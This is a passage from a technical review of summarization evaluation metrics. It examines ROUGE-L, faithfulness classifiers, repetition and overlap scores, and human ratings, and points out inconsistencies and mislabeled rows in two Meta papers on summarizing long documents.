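Judging a clause took about 41 seconds, so a summary with 30 clauses would take about 20 minutes. Raters can save time by judging a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked summaries much as the full ratings did, with a tau of 0.78 to 0.89, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Highlighting passages that might contain the evidence didn't help overall. Raters identified 92% of planted errors and correct statements with highlights and 93% without. Most said they still had to read the whole source.

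Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found another problem with rating whole summaries. Benchmarks usually assume the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the researchers suspected that raters accept summaries that are mostly right. To test this, they had five open models score every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the human labels correlated better with a summary's lowest sentence score, which represents the strict rule, or with its average.

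| Benchmark | Lowest score | Average score | Models for which the average matched better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The others were smaller versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

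Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one wrong verdict can completely change the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors their test could tolerate and checked 492 sentences by hand. All five models made fewer errors than that limit.

They also reviewed summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unsupported. Such summaries made up 40% of those labeled faithful in AggreFact-Other, 14% in HaluEval, 7% in DiverSumm and 2% in AggreFact-CNN. When a checker correctly flags one of these errors, the benchmark counts its answer as wrong.

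The evidence is weaker for long summaries. DiverSumm's summaries are the longest in the study, averaging 8.5 sentences, and only 5 of the 10 flagged sentences reviewed there were real errors. Its 563 summaries appear to be the same ones that make up five of the eight datasets used by Wan and colleagues. For 293 of them, the labels came from Koh's annotators, who judged every sentence separately. This may explain why the bias was less visible.

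## Using the measures together: two tests on long documents

In December 2024, researchers at Meta published two papers that applied most of these measures to the same long documents. The models are far out of date, so the results don't show how current systems perform. The papers are still worth a close look because they report many scores side by side, and several don't match their definitions.

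### Seven numbers for each system

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne et al., 2024) introduced a model that works on whole sentences instead of tokens. It represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, predicts the list for the next sentence, and converts that list back into words. The paper compared a 7-billion-parameter version with three ordinary language models of similar size. One test used 249 documents of about 5,000 words, each with human-written reference summaries at 5%, 10% and 20% of its length.

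These are the results when the instructions asked for 10%. CoLA is a classifier's estimate of how likely each sentence is to be grammatical. SH-4 and SH-5 are scores from two SEAHORSE classifiers. SH-4 measures faithfulness, and SH-5 measures whether the summary captures the main ideas.

| Model | Word ratio | ROUGE-L | Repetition (REP-4) | Fluency (CoLA) | Faithfulness (SH-4) | Main ideas (SH-5) | Source overlap (OVL-3) |
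|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.150 | 29.25 | 6.427 | 0.667 | 0.377 | 0.194 | 0.164 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.549 | 25.00 | 6.289 | 0.848 | 0.660 | 0.306 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.128 | 42.85 | 3.804 | 0.907 | 0.486 | 0.310 | 0.243 |
| Meta's model | 0.089 | 29.38 | 3.00 | 0.791 | 0.623 | 0.183 | 0.202 |

Gemma and Meta's model have almost the same ROUGE-L and would look equal in a paper that reported only that score, but their summaries were very different. Gemma's were longer than requested, had twice the repetition score and, according to the classifier, were much less faithful.

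Mistral's outputs averaged about 2,600 words, or 55% of the source's length, far over the limit of about 480 words. It had the highest source overlap and the best faithfulness score, as one would expect from a system that reproduces much of the document. Someone who chose a model for its faithfulness without checking the word ratio would pick Mistral, even though it had barely summarized the documents.

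Mistral's low ROUGE-L is also largely due to the length of its outputs. If an output is 55% as long as the source and contains every word of a 10% reference in the right order, its ROUGE-L is still only 2 × 10 ÷ (55 + 10), or 31 out of 100. Mistral scored 25. When the instructions asked for 5%, Mistral's average word ratio was 0.512. If every output had that ratio, the same calculation would limit ROUGE-L to about 18. The reported score is 21.36, so some outputs must have been much shorter than the rest. This contradicts Barrault and colleagues' statement that Mistral always produced about half the source's length.

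Llama had the best fluency and the highest ROUGE-L, by more than 13 points. It also narrowly led on main ideas, with outputs less than a quarter as long as Mistral's, but came third on faithfulness. Barrault and colleagues suggest that Llama may have seen some of the documents in training, or that the other two language models struggled with the long input.

Meta's model wrote the shortest summaries. They had the lowest repetition score and came close to Mistral's on faithfulness (SH-4), but they had the lowest score for main ideas (SH-5). If the classifiers are right, most of what the model wrote was supported by the source, but much of it wasn't important. The paper's discussion confuses the two scores. It credits the model with high SH-5 scores and explains that the summaries can be attributed to the source, which is what SH-4 measures. The model's SH-5 scores were in fact the lowest or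 second lowest at every length.

The discussion also describes Llama's summaries as closest to the requested length, but this is true only at 20%. Meta's model was closer at 5% and 10%.

At 20%, ROUGE-L and the other measures disagree again:

| Model | Word ratio | ROUGE-L | Repetition | Fluency | Faithfulness | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.257 | 33.32 | 9.188 | 0.603 | 0.425 | 0.239 |
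| Meta's model | 0.140 | 31.74 | 3.664 | 0.779 | 0.613 | 0.187 |

Gemma scores higher than Meta's model on ROUGE-L, but its repetition score is 2.5 times as high. Some of that gap comes from length, since Gemma's outputs were nearly twice as long and longer texts repeat more phrases. Because the paper reports word ratios, readers can make a fairer comparison between Gemma's summaries from the 10% test (word ratio 0.150) and those of Meta's model from the 20% test (0.140). Gemma's repetition score is still about 1.75 times as high in that comparison (6.427 against 3.664).

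The same paper also reports results for short news articles. On XSum, the human references had a faithfulness score of only 0.352, compared with 0.687 for Llama's summaries. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may be biased toward text written by language models. A simpler explanation for most of the gap is that the references are unfaithful to the articles, as Maynez and colleagues found for more than three-quarters of those they checked. Meta's model had the best ROUGE-L on XSum, at 23.71, which means its summaries overlapped most with the references, but its faithfulness score was nearly as low as theirs, at 0.358.

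### Scores that don't fit their definitions

Barrault and colleagues define OVL-3 as the proportion of the source's trigrams that appear in the output. As explained earlier, this score cannot go much above the word ratio, but Llama's outputs in the 10% test had a word ratio of 0.128 and an OVL-3 of 0.243.

The XSum references show the problem more clearly. They are about 5% as long as the articles, and only about 17% of their bigrams occur in the article. The share of copied trigrams must be lower, so OVL-3 should be below 0.01, but the reported value is 0.108.

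The second Meta paper, *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), probably contains the explanation. It lists a similar measure that counts single words and bigrams as well as trigrams, so one "the" in a summary matches every "the" in the source. In the bridge example, the reference shares 11 of the source's 32 words, 2 of its 31 bigrams and none of its 30 trigrams. Counting only trigrams gives 0, while pooling all three sizes gives 13/93, or 0.14.

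If OVL-3 is the pooled version, it depends heavily on common words and on length. The other results are consistent with this. OVL-3 rose for the three models whose summaries grew with the requested length. It barely changed for Mistral (0.532, 0.537 and 0.527), whose outputs stayed at about half the length of the source.

Copying from the source is an easy way to get a good faithfulness score, and OVL-3 can't show whether Meta's model got its 0.623 that way. The share of the output's trigrams that also appear in the source would show this.

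The paper is also inconsistent about whether higher or lower overlap is better. An upward arrow in its tables marks higher overlap as an improvement, but the text presents the lower scores of Meta's model as evidence that it writes more abstractive summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, however, an older model, T5, scored slightly lower than Meta's (0.174 against 0.177).

REP-4 has a simpler problem. The paper calls it the portion of duplicated 4-grams but reports a value of 9.188, and a portion can't exceed 1. The numbers make sense as percentages. The XSum references, which are single sentences, score 0.399. As a percentage, that is about one repeated 4-gram in every dozen summaries, whereas as a portion it would mean that 40% of the 4-grams in a typical journalist's sentence were repeats. Percentages also fit the human rate of about 0.6% that Welleck and colleagues found in Wikipedia text.

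### What human raters thought

Costa-jussà and colleagues assembled the long documents and reference summaries used in both papers. They chose 252 documents, averaging 4,814 words, from ten existing datasets that include court opinions, government reports, scientific articles, fiction and television transcripts. Professional writers and editors summarized each one at all three lengths, as did GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

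A separate group of 287 people judged the summaries, and each summary received three ratings. Raters read the source, scored the summary from 0 to 4 on faithfulness, main ideas, conciseness and readability, and then gave it an overall score from 0 to 10. They never saw the human reference beside a model's summary, so they had no reason to reward wording that matched the reference.

| Writer | ROUGE-L, 5% | Rating, 5% | ROUGE-L, 10% | Rating, 10% | ROUGE-L, 20% | Rating, 20% |
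|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 7.25 | 38.5 | 7.50 | 44.5 | 7.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4 | 6.27 | 43.4 | 6.42 | 46.7 | 6.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 | 6.32 | 42.9 | 6.63 | 46.9 | 6.60 |
| Human writers | – | 6.61 | – | 7.44 | – | 7.78 |

GPT-4o-mini ranked last on ROUGE-L at every length, but the raters ranked it first among the models. At the 5% and 10% lengths, the raters' ranking of the three models is the exact reverse of the ROUGE-L ranking.

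GPT-4o-mini also beat the human writers at 5%, which Costa-jussà and colleagues take as a sign that human references may not be worth collecting for short summaries. That conclusion needs more evidence. The writers were told to write about 250 words, while the models could exceed the target by up to 200 words. For a document of average length, a model's "5%" summary could have 441 words. Raters were told to expect all the main ideas even in the shortest version, so extra words would have helped. The paper doesn't report the word ratios of these summaries, so readers can't tell how much they helped.

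The instructions for writers and raters also conflicted. Writers had to follow the source's structure from top to bottom, but raters were told that merely shortening a document paragraph by paragraph doesn't make a good summary.

### A positive correlation with the wrong ranking

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the metrics by calculating their Spearman correlations with the human scores. They compared three of the metrics with scores on specific questions and the other three with the overall rating.

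| Automatic score | Human score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SH-4 | Faithfulness | 0.616 |
| CoLA | Readability | 0.595 |
| SH-5 | Main ideas | 0.445 |
| HelloEval, a language-model judge | Overall | 0.428 |
| ROUGE-L | Overall | 0.196 |
| Average of five metrics | Overall | 0.159 |

The first three correlations can't be compared directly with the last three, because predicting one quality may be easier than predicting an overall impression.

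The paper doesn't state how many data points went into the table, but its p-values reveal the number. For a correlation ρ calculated from *n* points, the usual test uses

*t* = ρ × √((*n* − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

The published p-values fit *n* = 90. For example, ρ = 0.428 with *n* = 90 gives *t* = 4.44 and a p-value of about 0.00003, as published. Ten datasets, three lengths and three models make 90 combinations, so each point is almost certainly an average over about 25 documents, and the correlations don't show how well a metric scores an individual summary. The same documents also appear at every length and for every model, so the points aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest.

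ROUGE-L correlates positively with the ratings, even though it ranks the best model last, because the 90 points mix different kinds of document. Summaries of court opinions had fairly high ROUGE-L scores and high ratings, while summaries of short stories were lower on both. These differences between datasets produce a positive correlation even if ROUGE-L orders the models wrongly within each dataset.

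Ten datasets with three summary lengths each give 30 comparisons of the same three models. The raters preferred GPT-4o-mini in 29 of them. This table shows how often each automatic score ranked the raters' favorite first, with ties counted as misses. Random guessing would match the raters about 10 times.

| Automatic score | Contests in which it picked the raters' favorite |
|---|---|
| Least repetition (REP-3) | 29 of 30 |
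| Main ideas (SH-5) | 28 of 30 |
| HelloEval | 27 of 29 |
| Fluency (CoLA) | 18 of 30 |
| Average of five metrics | 16 of 30 |
| Faithfulness (SH-4) | 15 of 30 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 of 30 |
| Coherence (COH-2) | 3 of 30 |

One HelloEval score is missing from the published results. Because the favorite was nearly always the same model, this is closer to one comparison repeated 30 times than to 30 independent tests. Any metric that happened to suit GPT-4o-mini's style would look excellent. HelloEval runs on GPT-4, a related model, and it also rated GPT-4o-mini above the human writers at 20%, where the raters disagreed. So the table doesn't establish that low repetition makes a good summary, but it does show that ROUGE-L's error was consistent across law, fiction and government reports, which isn't apparent from the correlation of 0.196.

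*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that ROUGE-L was similarly weak at measuring faithfulness. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.37 to 0.18 across several kinds of English and Chinese documents. FineSurE, which uses a language model to check summaries, had correlations of 0.39 to 0.85 in one set of results.

### The same summaries with different scores

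Both Meta papers tested Llama-3.1-8B on the long documents, so their scores should agree.

| Requested length | ROUGE-L in the two papers | Fluency | Faithfulness | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37.67 and 37.7 | 0.931 and 0.969 | 0.488 and 0.618 | 0.314 and 0.372 |
| 10% | 42.85 and 42.9 | 0.907 and 0.963 | 0.486 and 0.612 | 0.310 and 0.366 |
| 20% | 46.92 and 46.9 | 0.888 and 0.956 | 0.485 and 0.594 | 0.315 and 0.370 |

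The first number in each pair comes from Barrault and colleagues and the second from Costa-jussà and colleagues. ROUGE-L matches at all three lengths, which suggests that both papers scored the same summaries. But the faithfulness scores differ by 0.11 to 0.13, almost as much as the gap between Llama and Meta's model in the first paper. Anyone who compared Meta's 0.623 with Llama's 0.612 from the other paper would conclude that the two models were about equally faithful.

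The most likely cause is the way Costa-jussà and colleagues applied classifiers designed for short articles to long documents. They divided each source into pieces of at most 50 sentences, matched each piece with part of the summary and averaged the results. The median document has 295 sentences, which makes at least six pieces. SH-5 measures whether the summary captures the main ideas of each piece, so a summary that sensibly leaves out a minor chapter may lose points. The matching also assumes that the summary follows the source's order. If a summary brings together facts from distant chapters, the classifier may check a sentence against the wrong passage.

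Cleaning may also have contributed. Costa-jussà and colleagues removed phrases such as "Here is the summary:" from the models' outputs, which could affect the fluency score while barely changing ROUGE-L.

REP-3, their repetition score, has three definitions in the same paper. The bridge example's output C, which repeats one sentence three times, shows how much they differ. Output C has 33 n-grams of one to three words, 12 of them distinct.

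| Definition | Score for output C | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| All n-grams ÷ distinct n-grams, one to three words | 2.75 | 1 or more |
| Share of n-grams that occur more than once, one to three words | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| Portion of duplicated 4-grams | 0.56 | 0 to below 1 |

The published values run from 0.213 to 3.005. The highest comes from a related test in which models expanded a summary into a full document. None of the definitions allows that whole range, but the first ratio minus 1 would, because it equals the number of repeats divided by the number of distinct n-grams. Output C would score 1.75 by that formula. The program may have calculated this, but the paper doesn't give the formula.

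The human baseline also contains a mistake. The main results give the human summaries REP-3 scores of 0.308 at 5%, 0.395 at 10% and 0.244 at 20%, so people appear to repeat themselves least in their longest summaries. Averaging the scores for the ten datasets gives 0.244, 0.308 and 0.395. The values are the same, but they are in the wrong rows of the main results, as are the human scores for fluency, coherence, faithfulness and main ideas. In the correct order, human repetition rises with length, as it does for the models, and is lower than that of all three models at every length.

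### Why an average of the scores misleads

A table with seven columns is hard to read, and it is tempting to reduce it to one number. Costa-jussà and colleagues tried this with

average = (fluency + coherence + faithfulness + main ideas − repetition) ÷ 5

The five-part measure correlated less strongly with overall ratings than ROUGE-L did. It picked the raters' favorite in only 16 of the 30 contests, although two of its parts did so in almost all of them.

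Much of the problem comes from the coherence measure, COH-2, which scores how similar each sentence is to the one two places after it, assuming that a coherent text stays on its subject. But the sentences in a repetitive text are also very similar, and output C would get a perfect COH-2 score. The formula therefore subtracts points for repetition and adds some of them back for coherence.

On scientific articles at 5%, Llama-70B had a higher average than GPT-4o-mini (0.533 against 0.468), although raters scored GPT-4o-mini higher (7.4 against 6.2). Coherence, on which Llama-70B scored 0.884 and GPT-4o-mini 0.568, accounts for 0.063 of the 0.065 gap between the averages, so the differences on the other four measures almost cancel out. When all scores have equal weight, those that vary widely between systems affect the gap between averages more than those that hardly vary, regardless of which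 matter more to readers.

Length also distorts the average. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 0.496 for the 5% summaries to 0.443 for the 20% summaries, although its human rating rose from 7.25 to 7.52. Nearly two-thirds of the drop came from repetition, which tends to increase as text gets longer.

Better components would remove some of these faults, but an average would still let strength in one area make up for failure in another, which readers may not accept. Suppose someone scores the four bridge outputs on ROUGE-L, new wording (1 minus the copied share of trigrams), lack of repetition (1 minus the 4-gram repetition rate) and faithfulness (1 if the summary is faithful, 0 if not).

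| Output | ROUGE-L | New wording | Lack of repetition | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.79 |
| B (copied) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C (repeating) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.70 |
| D (false) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 |

The false summary ranks second, ahead of two faithful ones, although either of those would be more useful to anyone planning to cross the bridge.

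Averaging metrics into a single score is still common. *LongBench Pro (2026)*, a benchmark for models that read long documents, scores summaries half on ROUGE-L and half on similarity of meaning, but neither measure compares the summary with the source.

Averaging is especially unhelpful when two measures move in opposite directions. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* compared 12 ways of producing summaries: GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, the same model with eight more elaborate prompting methods, and the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5. Over eight datasets, including scientific papers and book chapters, BERTScore against the reference and AlignScore against the source had a correlation of −0.685. GPT-5's summaries resembled the references least (lowest BERTScore) and looked the most faithful (highest AlignScore), but an average would place GPT-5 somewhere in the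 middle. AlignScore tends to drop when only the wording changes, so a measure of copying would help to show whether GPT-5's lead comes from fewer errors or from wording closer to the source.

### What to report

These problems suggest keeping the scores separate, stating how each was calculated, giving the length, and running the same programs on the human references.

| What readers need to know | A suitable score | Details to give with it |
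|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | ROUGE-L F1 | Software, stemming and whether it works sentence by sentence |
| Copying | Share of the output's trigrams found in the source, plus median fragment density | How the program counts repeated n-grams |
| Repetition | 4-gram repetition rate | Whether the system blocks repeated n-grams |
| Faithfulness | A checker's average and its lowest sentence score | Model, instructions and how it divides the source |
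| Main-idea coverage | A checker's score or the share of a list of key points included | Who or what chose the points |
| Length | Word ratio | The requested ratio and how much lengths varied |

Separate scores are most useful when systems have different strengths. *SAUCE (2026)*, which evaluates summaries of conversations, found that GPT-4o wrote the most faithful summaries but covered less content than Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 covered the most. Someone preparing a legal record might reasonably choose GPT-4o, while someone looking for topics to follow up might choose DeepSeek-R1.

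Keeping the scores separate also helps to locate a fault. In one example from *SAUCE*, a system's summary of a machine-translated conversation scored 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.44 for coverage. When the system worked from automatic speech recognition followed by machine translation, faithfulness was almost the same, at 0.84, but coverage fell to 0.20. The extra step seems to have made the summary lose content without adding false statements, a distinction that an average of the two scores would hide.

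Human ratings are also more informative when they score each quality separately. Liu and colleagues had people rate human summaries and those of five recent models on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. The human summaries scored higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The researchers argue that a single overall preference can hide this trade-off, because raters find it hard to separate fluent writing from useful content.

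A study that needs a single ranking should show how much the ranking depends on the weights. *Gavel (2026)*, a test of summaries of long legal cases, combines content and writing style using an adjustable weight. It finds that many changes in rank involve models that were nearly tied. It also reports precision and recall separately on a checklist of case details, so readers can apply their own priorities.

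Papers need to state their formulas, even for length. *Reasoning or Not?* defines compression as the source's length divided by the summary's, so a 300-word summary of a 6,000-word report scores 20. Liu and colleagues use a compression ratio that is lower for shorter summaries, so the same summary would presumably score 0.05. Without the formula, a reader told that one system has "higher compression" can't tell which system wrote less. For copying, Katwe and colleagues state that they divide the number of shared bigrams by the number of bigrams in the summary, which is enough to avoid the confusion over OVL-3.

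Lengths make it possible to rule out a dull explanation for an interesting result. *Gavel* reports each model's average summary length and finds that, among models of the same family, length alone accounts for only a small part of the differences in score. The length of the source matters as well. *MMLDSum-LLM (2026)*, which tests summaries of long documents with images, breaks its results down by source length:

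| Model | ROUGE-L, shortest documents (about 4,000 tokens) | ROUGE-L, longest documents (about 64,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Qwen-VL-Max's ROUGE-L fell by more than a third, but a GPT-4o judge gave it fairly stable scores at all lengths. Its summaries may have moved away from the references' wording without becoming much worse. The small model beat GPT-5 on ROUGE for very long documents, but this may not mean its summaries were better, because its training rewarded ROUGE directly. Paulus and colleagues found that a system trained that way can gain ROUGE points without pleasing readers.

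Scores for human references make the other scores easier to interpret. Llama's SH-5 score of 0.31 is less bad than it looks, because the human summaries in *LCFO* scored only between 0.36 and 0.42, once the values are put in the right rows. Those values can't be used as a baseline for the other paper, since the classifiers gave different results there. Barrault and colleagues had the references for all the long documents and could have scored them with their own programs, as they did for the news articles.

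The levels of copying and repetition in human-written summaries remain reasonable targets, but departing from them may be justified. *BLooP* describes a method that copies somewhat more in order to be more faithful. It reports both measures, along with human ratings that showed no loss of readability, so readers can judge the tradeoff.

The references' faithfulness scores are useful for checking the dataset, but a system shouldn't try to match them (XSum's is 0.352, for example). Writers sometimes add outside material deliberately. The instructions for one dataset used by Liu and colleagues invited writers to explain technical terms to ordinary readers. The human summaries scored below the average of the five models when checked only against the source, but this disadvantage disappeared when the researchers also checked the same statements against outside knowledge.
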